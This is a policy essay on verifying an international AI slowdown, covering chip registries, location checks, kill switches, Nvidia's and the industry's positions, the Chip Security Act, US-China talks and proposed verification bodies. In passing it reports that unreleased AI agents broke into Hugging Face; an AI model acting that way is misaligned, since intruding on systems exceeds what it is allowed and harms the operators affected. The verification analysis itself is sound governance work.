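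A licence is more useful for enforcement than for verification. A chip that is still running at full speed has probably been licensed, but its owner may not be following the rules.

Location verification only produces information about where a chip is. A chip that fails the check keeps working at full speed until somebody acts. A remote off switch, which public debate often confuses with location verification, lets a distant authority stop the chip and so gives that authority power over the owner's business.

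Location checks and kill switches don't require each other, but people understandably confuse them because some proposals have included both. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Representative Bill Foster originally wanted rules to track exported chips and also to stop unlicensed ones from starting up, which is technically harder. *5G CATS* describes a device that checks location and can also act against chips in the wrong place. The Chip Security Act, now before Congress, includes a provision that it may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

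Off switches would be much harder for other countries to accept, because a country that imports its chips would be giving the exporter a way to shut down its data centres. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might reduce this worry, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

### How ready the methods are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some, such as export controls and checks of cloud billing records, can be deployed now. Near-term mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Others need research and development, and a few are speculative. The table shows the paper's ratings for the methods that depend most on chip companies.

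| Method | Readiness in April 2026 | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Near-term | How many chips exist and who should have them | Where they are now |
| Location verification | Near-term in software; strong protection against tampering needs research | That the chip's key is within a certain distance | Who is using the chip, or for what |
| Signed reports | Near-term with commercial security; research needed to withstand states | That the chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered | Where it is or what it computed |
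| Records of computation | Needs research | How much the chip computed, and perhaps on which model | What other chips did |
| Licence limits | Needs research; remote shutdown is politically speculative | That somebody authorised the chip to run | That its use followed the rules |

The methods a treaty would need most are mostly the least ready. They may require less security than it seems, though, because the paper argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof. It may be enough for tampering to leave marks that an inspector can find later, as with the seals on nuclear material.

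The paper also finds that few of the 20 mechanisms suit voluntary self-regulation. It rates registries and location tracking as poor fits because they need cooperation between many companies. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds suggests this is a little too pessimistic, since one dominant supplier can impose a check on its own customers without waiting for its competitors.

Time may be the bigger problem. The hardest features would take five and a half to eight years to develop and deploy, so if work had begun in April 2026, they would be in place between late 2031 and 2034. The paper estimates that chip manufacturing could become too dispersed for such rules by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. Developers that want to be able to slow down in 2027 or 2028 would have to rely on registries, location checks and inspections.

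### Older chips, rented chips and Chinese chips

New features don't help with chips already in use. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100, but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that the H100 is secure enough against owners who reinstall old firmware with known weaknesses.

These older chips will matter less for the largest models as newer ones outnumber them. But about 0.2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days, so under a fixed cap on training compute, the verifier would have to keep track of old chips for as long as they worked. The parties could scrap the old chips, inspect them in person or attach outside devices that record their network traffic.

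Rented chips pose a different problem, because a chip in Malaysia can pass every location and integrity check while a developer in another country uses it over the internet. Only the cloud company knows who the customer is, and it may see only part of the customer's work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could have been split into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. If the customer had spread those jobs across many cloud companies, the companies would have had to compare their records to notice that the jobs were connected.

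Nvidia also has no control over what the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon put in their chips. In 2025 those chips were still well behind Nvidia's in quality and scale, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but China was reportedly trying to triple its output of AI chips within a year. If tracking drove foreign buyers towards Chinese chips, a registry that covered only American designs would gradually become less complete.

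An agreement with China would need Huawei and its manufacturers to provide the same records as Nvidia and TSMC. American inspectors would have as much trouble trusting Huawei's signatures as Chinese inspectors would trusting Nvidia's. This is a good reason to develop monitoring devices that both sides can examine and attach to either company's chips.

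## Whether chip companies would cooperate

A chip registry needs the manufacturers' serial numbers, and location verification needs the designers' keys and firmware. Chip companies' willingness to supply these would probably depend on whether it helped them sell chips. Most of the evidence about their attitude comes from a narrower dispute over whether American companies should have to track the chips they export to prevent smuggling to China.

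### What they could lose

Chip companies that cooperate risk losing sales, because some buyers won't want hardware that reports to an American company, whatever the reports contain. The technology trade association ITI (2025) warned that Chinese chipmakers could market their products as "tracking-free", leaving American allies to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private. According to DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, tracking would raise doubts abroad about the reliability of American AI technology in general.

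If tracking stopped smuggling, Nvidia would also lose the revenue it now earns from chips that are later smuggled. This loss may be small while demand exceeds supply, because other customers would buy those chips.

A chip company may also face less legal risk if it doesn't know where its chips are. US export law treats a seller more harshly if it knew, or had good reason to know, that a buyer would divert the goods. When congressional investigators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December 2026, he denied in a prepared statement that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed was diverting or would divert chips ..." (Gioino, 2026, *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China*). A company could hardly make that defence if its own software had shown that the chips were in China.

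China's regulators can also put pressure on Nvidia. PBS News' *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026) describes testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer that the company once accepted "non-public" conditions from them to win approval for an important deal. The conditions may have had nothing to do with tracking, but secret terms would make it harder for a verifier that relied on Nvidia's records to convince each government that the company had no private understanding with the other.

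### What they could gain

Chip companies' main reward for cooperating would be permission to sell. The original text of the Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, suggested that security features could make export controls more flexible and allow larger shipments to more countries. Tracking could also protect a careful company from accusations by giving it evidence of where its chips were.

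Customers could ask for verification features too. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute, and if they all wanted chips that could prove how they had been used, Nvidia would find it hard to refuse. Developers such as Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, could ask for the same features in their cloud contracts.

Some simple arithmetic shows when the reward is large enough. Suppose a chip company sells a certain amount in a region each year. Let *b* be the chance that its government bans those sales if the chips are untracked, *b*′ the chance if they are tracked, and *ℓ* the share of sales it would lose because customers dislike tracking. Tracking raises the company's expected sales if

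(1 − *b*′)(1 − *ℓ*) > 1 − *b*.

In an example with invented numbers, if tracking cuts the chance of a ban from 30 percent to 10 percent, a chip company benefits unless tracking costs it more than 22 percent of its sales. If tracking cuts the chance only from 12 percent to 10 percent, losing just over 2 percent of sales leaves the company worse off. The cost of the tracking itself barely matters, since Avellar and Grunewald's estimates come to less than $14 million in the first year.

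A company might resist tracking because it expects to lose many customers, doesn't believe the threat of a ban, or expects the ban to come anyway. In 2025 the threat looked weak. Transformer quotes the historian Chris Miller, who saw the White House moving towards protecting American chip companies' market share. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing a bill that would require tracking and ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Tracking can't save those sales, but it could help Nvidia keep selling to countries such as Malaysia.

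### Nvidia's statement on back doors

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators asked Nvidia whether its H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market, contained back doors (hidden ways for an outsider to get in). American lawmakers had proposed compulsory tracking of chips a couple of months earlier, which seems to have added to the regulators' concern.

Nvidia replied in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, arguing that a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. Its chips are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, where an unexpected shutdown could be dangerous. Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government introduced in 1993 that gave officials a way to read the messages. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with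 the system.

These are good arguments against secret access and remote off switches, but they are much weaker against location verification, which needs neither. Transformer explains that Nvidia treats back doors and tracking as one commercial problem because either could make foreign customers trust its chips less.

Nvidia did accept software for monitoring and diagnosis if the user knows about it and agrees. It described features like finding a lost phone as "optional software features, controlled by the user". A verifier can't rely on a check that the owner may switch off at any time. However, a developer could consent once by joining an agreement that required it to keep the check running, and the verifier would treat a missing report as a failure. Nvidia would then only be supplying the tool, which its stated principles allow.

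Four months later, Nvidia announced such a tool, Fleet Intelligence. At first the company would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, but within a year it was telling neoclouds abroad to use it.

### What the industry said in public and in private

The semiconductor industry has opposed mandatory tracking from the start. In July 2025, several industry groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider requirements they called "burdensome" and to have the technology reviewed first. In March 2026, John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American association of chip companies, said its members could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (*SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026)).

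Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, gave a different account in November. He told *MIT Technology Review* that when he discussed the technical requirements with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

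Researchers' demonstrations on Nvidia's chips are better evidence that the company can do it than Foster's recollection, which would be weak on its own because he wants the bill to pass.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Neuffer was speaking for many companies, including Nvidia's smaller rival AMD, and a method that Nvidia could introduce with a software update might be much harder for another firm to introduce. "Potentially infeasible" may also refer to protection against determined tampering, which still needs research. Even so, Nvidia could have said publicly what its own chips could do, but it let its association raise doubts about feasibility instead.

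Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. That question is more useful for an AI agreement, because the answer would show what the company wanted in return for adopting them.

### What Huang told Congress

In 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. He also said he had "great confidence" that its customers were not sending the chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*).

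Both statements could be true, because many of Nvidia's direct customers resell the chips. If the chips are smuggled two or three sales later, Nvidia's confidence in its direct customers is of little use to a verifier, who would need to track the chips.

Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that Nvidia stopped selling to in June 2025. Mollman reports that, according to Huang, Nvidia had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and suspected the company of keeping some of the boxes from Nvidia's inspectors. A chip company can evidently inspect its customers' data centres, notice something odd and cut off supplies, which is roughly what a verifier would want it to do.

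It is less clear how voluntary this was. Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that it had blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, since the US government had neither blacklisted the company nor formally warned Nvidia about it. But Gioino notes that, the month before, Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Huang also told the senators that he still didn't believe Megaspeed had diverted any chips. An inspector under an agreement would have to report the unopened boxes as a failure, whatever the inspector believed was inside.

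Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Fleet Intelligence was a way "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose Nvidia had earlier declined to discuss. He said the company had created new posts to oversee compliance and national security, and he promised to share information about possible diversion. At the time, Nvidia was under investigation and the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was asking whether such companies could be trusted "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia has become more cooperative as the consequences of refusing have become more serious. This suggests that governments can change its behaviour, but it doesn't show what Nvidia would do without the pressure.

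### What the Chip Security Act would require

The bill behind much of this pressure has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. In June the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill.

Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, advanced data-centre chips that companies export, or move between or within foreign countries, would need a "chip security mechanism". This is any reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a prohibited destination, such as a country under a US arms embargo. The Commerce Department would choose among:

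- periodic audits or stock counts at the customer's site;
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them;
- location verification with a trusted landmark server;
- other methods that give "significant confidence".

The first two need no new technology and would suit a data centre that isn't connected to the internet. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

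| Step | Deadline | Date if the bill became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable methods | 210 days after enactment | 29 July 2027 |
| Draft rules | 270 days after enactment | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rules, with the requirement in force | One year after enactment | 31 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger methods | Two years after enactment | 31 December 2028 |
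| Requirement to use stronger methods, if Commerce wants one | Two years after the assessment | 31 December 2030 |

Huizenga's text meets several of the industry's objections. It must not be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, a *geofence* (a feature that stops a chip working outside a permitted area) or location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and the department found that its other powers were not enough to deal with untracked foreign chips. Commerce would also recommend easier export rules for chips that have the mechanisms, so companies might get something in return.

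Some supporters think this makes the Act too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, notes that the committee's March version gave Commerce a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner could hide any violations before the inspectors arrive.

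The March text also said the final rule must make companies tell Commerce when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but the June text says only that the rule *may* do so. A verifier would care about this change more than about most of the deadlines, because a failed check is useful only if it is reported.

Rehman points out that the Act would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, which could later help to verify a treaty. The June version keeps the record optional, but it lets Commerce demand the necessary information from anybody involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips.

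Opponents of the Act propose spending more on the agency that enforces export controls instead. Trained inspectors would help, and the Act's audits would need some too. But inspectors would still have to find chips that have changed hands several times, and they could use location verification to decide where to start looking.

The Act had not become law by 8 December 2026. Five days earlier, Scott had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The defence bill's text, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, but the House had not yet voted on it (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The text draws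 on the language of the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026), though negotiators may have changed some of the June details.

### From export control to a shared scheme

Chip companies have been resisting a rule that one government would impose on its own exporters to keep chips away from some of the world's biggest customers. A verification agreement between the United States and China would remove some of the reasons they gave but not others, so we can't conclude from this record that they would fight one.

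| Objection to one-sided tracking | Under a scheme that included China |
|---|---|
| Customers could switch to untracked Chinese chips | Mostly disappears, if Chinese designers track theirs too |
| Foreign buyers don't want Washington to know where their chips are | Weaker, if an international body gets the results |
| New features could create security holes | Remains |
| The methods may not work | Weak for location; still strong for records of what a chip computed |

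A shared scheme might also keep markets open. If the United States could check that Chinese data centres were following agreed rules, it would have less reason to ban sales to them, and Nvidia could keep customers it is about to lose. This is probably the strongest incentive anyone could offer a chip company. But the US government would have to allow the sales, and officials who restrict chips to weaken China's military would not relax those restrictions merely because a developer in Beijing had stayed under a training cap.

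Nvidia can verify the location of its chips, which costs little and doesn't affect the chips' performance. A limit on training would require records of what chips computed, and these would take much more engineering. A company that could easily supply location verification might have sound reasons to refuse to supply these records.

### What a slowdown would do to sales

Tracking exports could leave a chip company's total sales almost unchanged, but an agreement to slow down AI could reduce them. If the five leading developers all used about half of their compute for research and development in 2025, as OpenAI did, that work used about a fifth of the world's compute. Even if it stopped completely, most existing chips would still be in use.

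That is less reassuring to a company whose income depends on selling new chips. Suppose customers own 15 million chips and had planned to own 30 million a year later, which would mean buying 15 million more. If a slowdown makes them settle for 22.5 million, they buy only 7.5 million. The world's stock of chips still grows by half, but the chip company's sales are half of what it expected.

A chip company therefore has a strong financial reason to oppose a long slowdown, even one that lets ordinary use of AI keep growing. A 14-day wait between models, like Anthropic's, would not give it that reason. An agreement might also create some sales, because owners would have to replace older chips that lacked the required security features.

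Developers and chip companies could disagree about a verification tool. Anthropic needs a reliable way to check on its rivals before it will slow down. Nvidia might support such a tool because it could reopen markets, but might also oppose it because it would make a slowdown possible.

### Companies other than Nvidia

Nvidia has been at the centre of the public argument, and its competitors don't all have the same interests. AMD belongs to the association that opposes the Act. If only Nvidia tracked its chips, AMD could win over customers who disliked tracking, so it has little reason to start tracking first. If tracking became compulsory for everyone, AMD would lose that advantage and have to pay for its own system.

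Google designs AI chips but mostly keeps them in its own data centres and rents out access to them. It could meet the Act's requirements abroad fairly easily by stating that it still had all its chips, and it wouldn't have to persuade buyers to accept tracking. Google also develops AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction of Amodei's plan. Google is therefore well placed to try out verification features, although rivals would want someone else to check the results.

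TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, could count them before they ship. This would be much less intrusive than tracking them afterwards, but it would reveal how many chips each customer had ordered, which customers consider confidential. The June version of the Act exempts companies that only manufacture chips from its security requirements. Commerce could still ask these companies for information for its record, so TSMC might contribute to a partial registry without adding anything to the chips.

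Huawei and other Chinese designers benefit if American chips are tracked and theirs are not. A shared scheme would end that advantage, so they would presumably join only if Beijing told them to or they received something valuable in exchange. Access to foreign chip-making machines might attract them. But Congress is moving to reduce that access through the MATCH Act, another part of the defence bill, which would press American allies to sell China fewer of these machines.

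### Voluntary, paid-for and compelled help

When a chip company helps voluntarily, it decides what to check, who sees the results and when to stop. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed were voluntary, at least formally. Such help can begin quickly and is useful for trying out methods, but a rival government could not rely on it.

Chip companies would probably need money or market access in return for adding features that record a chip's computations, since they would bear the engineering cost and the benefit would go to everyone who wants the agreement. A few big cloud companies could cover that cost through the prices they pay for chips. Governments could offer larger export quotas for chips that have the features, an idea already in the 2025 bill.

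Other companies would also like to be paid for verification. OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) reports that six technology-tracking firms endorsed the Chip Security Act in June 2026. One of them was GeoComply, which sells location checks (*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*). Their endorsement is weak evidence that tracking is a good policy, because they could profit from it. But it suggests that a verifier would not have to depend on Nvidia for every part of the system.

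The law can compel companies that neither volunteer nor accept the terms offered, though they may do only the minimum. If Commerce accepted periodic audits as sufficient, a company could comply with the Chip Security Act for years without adding anything to its chips. Foster plans a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and somebody would verify the licence before the chips could connect. That is much closer to the remote control Nvidia rejected in 2025, so Nvidia's cooperation on chip location is weak evidence of how it would respond to the bill.

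The American requirements also fall short of what an agreement with China would need. The June text would not apply any requirement to chips inside the United States, which are the ones a Chinese inspector would most want to count. Nvidia could not simply volunteer information about them either, because it would be telling a rival power about American data centres, some of which do military work. Its customers would object, and the US government could forbid the disclosure.

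## What companies cannot verify without governments

AI companies could verify a good deal without any government, using shared evaluators, audited training records, cloud bills and chip-location checks. Some of this has already begun.

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), five state legislators called on every frontier developer to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The legislators, who had sponsored the laws of New York, Illinois and California, issued the statement on 3 September 2026. They wanted the developers to negotiate the framework jointly and third parties to be able to verify it. They didn't mean it to replace legislation, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

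A pause carries the most antitrust risk when competitors negotiate the limit with each other, and state legislators can't exempt anyone from federal law. The legislators' statement proposes no penalty for a developer that refuses to join or later leaves. Even if the five largest developers all joined and complied, the framework would cover only about 40 percent of the world's AI compute.

### Tasks that need a state

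| Task | What companies can do | What a state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | Invite evaluators, for as long as they like | Order a developer to open its records |
| Finding undeclared sites | Compare sales records and cloud bills | Use spies and intercepted messages, and search buildings |
| Reaching developers abroad | Refuse to sell or rent them chips | Negotiate with their government |
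| Protecting secrets | Improve their own security | Catch foreign spies and vet inspectors |
| Punishing violations | Charge contractual penalties, cut off supplies | Impose fines, prison sentences or sanctions |

Governments can compel access, but they haven't used that power much. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, points out that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce limits inside the United States today, without any new technology.

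That threat doesn't help with undeclared data centres, especially those in other countries. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and how they use it. If governments wanted an agreement before better tools were ready, these agencies would probably have to do much of the checking. Companies can't do this job, because a developer that hacked a rival or bribed its engineers would be committing a crime.

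Developers also rent chips across borders. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A verifier checking on Moonshot would need records from the cloud company there, and might need the Thai government's help to get them.

IFP says that well-resourced state-backed hackers can already steal model weights and that AI companies can't stop them. It wants the government to build a data centre that could withstand such attacks, and cites a RAND estimate that a first version would cost $37–50 million. That is roughly a third of the cost of renting the computing power for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, so money isn't the main obstacle. Developers have much less experience than governments in keeping out foreign intelligence services.

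Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests punishing violations by restricting access to chips. A government could refuse to let a developer accumulate large numbers of chips unless the developer followed the rules. Countries whose regulation had not passed international inspection could not import advanced chips at all. Belfield thinks the chip supply chain suits this because many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The threat would be weaker against a country that makes its own chips, as China is trying to do.

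### How much time the American lead would buy

The case for including China in a slowdown goes like this:

1. Chinese developers will keep going at full speed unless an agreement covers them.
2. American companies and their government won't accept falling behind.
3. So a slowdown by American companies alone can last only until Chinese developers catch up.
4. Anyone who wants a longer slowdown therefore needs China to take part.

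Amodei accepts this, as Berkowitz reported in September.

Estimates of the American lead over China are rough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) put American models "at least several months" ahead. IFP later used historical trends to estimate a lead of about eight months.

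Suppose the lead is *L* months, and American developers slow to a fraction *r* of their normal pace while Chinese developers, who normally improve just as fast, carry on. The gap closes by 1 − *r* months every month, so the lead lasts

*L*/(1 − *r*)

months. An eight-month lead would last eight months if the Americans stopped completely, 16 if they worked at half speed and 32 at three-quarters speed. But the delay is eight months in every case. After 16 months at half speed, for example, American models would be where they would otherwise have been after eight. A gentler slowdown may spread the extra time more usefully, but it doesn't produce any more of it.

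The calculation could be wrong in either direction. Being eight months behind means that Chinese models are now as good as American ones were eight months ago. If American models improved twice as fast over those months as Chinese models do now, Chinese developers would need 16 months to reach the current American level. But a Chinese developer that stole the newest American weights could catch up in a day.

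Chinese progress may also depend partly on American progress. In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, and American companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. The newsletter *America First* therefore argues that slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but admits that this is speculation. If a share *k* of Chinese progress came from copying and slowed in proportion to American progress, an American slowdown would gain *L*/(1 − *k*) months, where *L* is the American lead in months. If *k* were one half, an eight-month lead would give 16 months.

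This is probably too generous, because Chinese developers could go on copying the models that American companies had already released, and might not slow down until they had nearly caught up. *America First* also suggests that companies could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing down much internally. That would protect the lead, but it wouldn't address the danger that worries Amodei, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased models.

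The United States could instead try to lengthen its lead. IFP estimates that it has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that stricter controls on chips and chip-making machines could raise this to more than a hundred times. Countering distillation might add about seven months, by an American industry estimate. In the best case, IFP thinks the lead might exceed two years. Anthropic wrote in May that 12 to 24 months was possible. (Anthropic would of course benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors were further behind.)

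Even a long lead would not last. IFP says the compute needed to reach a given level of capability may be falling tenfold a year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of the compute could train an equally capable model about two years later.

Anthropic and IFP expect a bigger US lead to help in negotiations with China. It might, but the measures that lengthen the lead are among those China most wants removed. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington in September. The US government could offer chips to China in exchange for inspections, or keep the chips and accept a shorter slowdown. Companies can lobby for either, but they can't make the trade themselves.

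### What China has said

Chinese officials have said more about keeping AI under control than about slowing it down. At the White House in September, Xi called for ensuring that the "development of AI is always under human control". When Amodei proposed his plan that month, Beijing called it a Cold War script, as Stan reported. Neither statement included an offer to admit inspectors.

In July China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many countries besides China would raise this objection to a verification scheme that depends on withholding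 chips.

Chinese policymakers may not be pursuing the same goal as American developers. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that they weren't aiming for artificial general intelligence (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). If he is right, they would give up less by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, but they would also have less reason to fear what the cap is meant to prevent. Chinese developers may also have different goals from the policymakers. Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek described himself as caught in an arms race.

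### What the Trump administration has said and done

President Trump has publicly resisted new limits on AI. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Just before meeting Xi that week, he wrote, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed. Vice President JD Vance described AI companies as "begging the government to regulate them". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* adds that in mid-September none of the companies calling for restraint had named a model they would delay because of it, though Anthropic did delay a model in November.

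The administration was negotiating at the same time:

- **May:** At a summit in Beijing, the two countries agreed to start talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
- **September:** They held the first talks in the United States, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese commerce ministry's account). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) then announced that the two sides would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.
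- **November:** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

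The dialogue between the US and China doesn't commit either country to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had urged them in September to discuss pacing, but the accounts by Xinhua and Bessent don't mention pacing. Bessent said in November that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

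The agreements would also be hard to verify. Each government would learn through the incident channel only what the other chose to report. The military promise would be even harder to check, because an inspector who watched an officer press a button could not tell whether the officer had made the decision or had only approved one made by software.

Still, the channel could help with verification. If American intelligence learned of a serious incident that China had not reported, Washington would have some evidence of how far to trust Chinese declarations. Beijing could test American declarations the same way. Former US officials told Chow that the talks also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses.

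### Preparing to verify before there is an agreement

IFP wants the government to prepare so that any later agreement could restrict the most dangerous research and leave other uses of AI alone. It doesn't recommend slowing down now. Without better tools, it argues, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. It estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on technical methods for AI verification.

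Its main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. AI and cloud companies would contribute hardware and expertise, and the government would say what an international agreement might need to verify. IFP thinks a charity could run the consortium without the government, but doubts that the leading developers would then cooperate closely enough.

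The consortium would also hold a contest in cheating:

1. Each team gets a small cluster that uses less than one megawatt, enough for about 700 H100s, and a budget to build verification tools.
2. The teams make mock agreements about how they will use their chips.
3. A team wins prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team has broken one.

I think the contest is the most useful of the 23 recommendations, because engineers have tested few of the proposed methods against anyone trying to defeat them. It couldn't reproduce everything a government could do with 100,000 chips and an intelligence service, but a method that fails against a motivated team with a few hundred chips would also fail against a state.

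After the contest, the consortium would build a complete data centre with verification built in, and intelligence agencies would try to fool it. IFP also wants the US defence research agency DARPA to fund prototypes, as its predecessor did for detecting nuclear tests in the 1960s. American and Chinese officials could meanwhile use their existing dialogue to discuss which tools they would accept, and whether to inspect each other or leave inspections to a third party.

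IFP also wants American spies to target Chinese AI executives and researchers. States have often spied on each other while negotiating arms control, so spying and inspections are compatible. But a Chinese official who read both recommendations would have good reason to worry that the inspectors might be spies.

### The role of companies in a draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, have drafted a much stricter agreement. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its governing council, which other states could join later.

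Companies would have no seat on the treaty's governing body. They would have to report their chips, move them into monitored facilities, give inspectors continuous physical access and stop certain kinds of research. Inspectors would also interview researchers and receive reports from whistleblowers. Governments would impose these requirements by law, so the treaty would not depend on a developer's promise to slow down.

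The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Running at 40 percent of peak performance, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach the monitored one.

A limit this low makes hidden chips much harder to find. About 290 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a hundred days while using around 0.4 megawatts, too little power to stand out in a satellite image. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on police and intelligence agencies, compulsory reports and supply-chain records to locate existing chips. Lowering the limit reduces how much a verifier can learn from a few large, cooperative companies.

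Countries that stop development can also lose their lead, just as companies can. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up, probably within a couple of years. They conclude that the agreement has to cover the whole world, through persuasion where possible and through sanctions or disruption of forbidden projects where not. They acknowledge that the political will for this doesn't exist, that the United States would lose its lead, and that sensitive information could leak.

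### If governments ran frontier AI

Governments might take over frontier development, as they did with nuclear weapons. Belfield describes a partial version of this, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. The partnership would start with a pilot, absorb the remaining projects and eventually make agreements with adversaries.

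If governments owned AI models, as they own nuclear weapons, they would not have to ask developers for their records, and they could promise each other to stop training without first persuading a chief executive.

A government running its own frontier AI project would still need the companies' help. The people who understand the training code would mostly be former employees of the developers, and the chips would still come from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. If engineers resigned or a chip company refused to add monitoring features, the government could struggle to show a rival what the project's computers were doing. It would have more trouble compelling a few hundred experts to explain a company's files well than compelling the company to hand them over.

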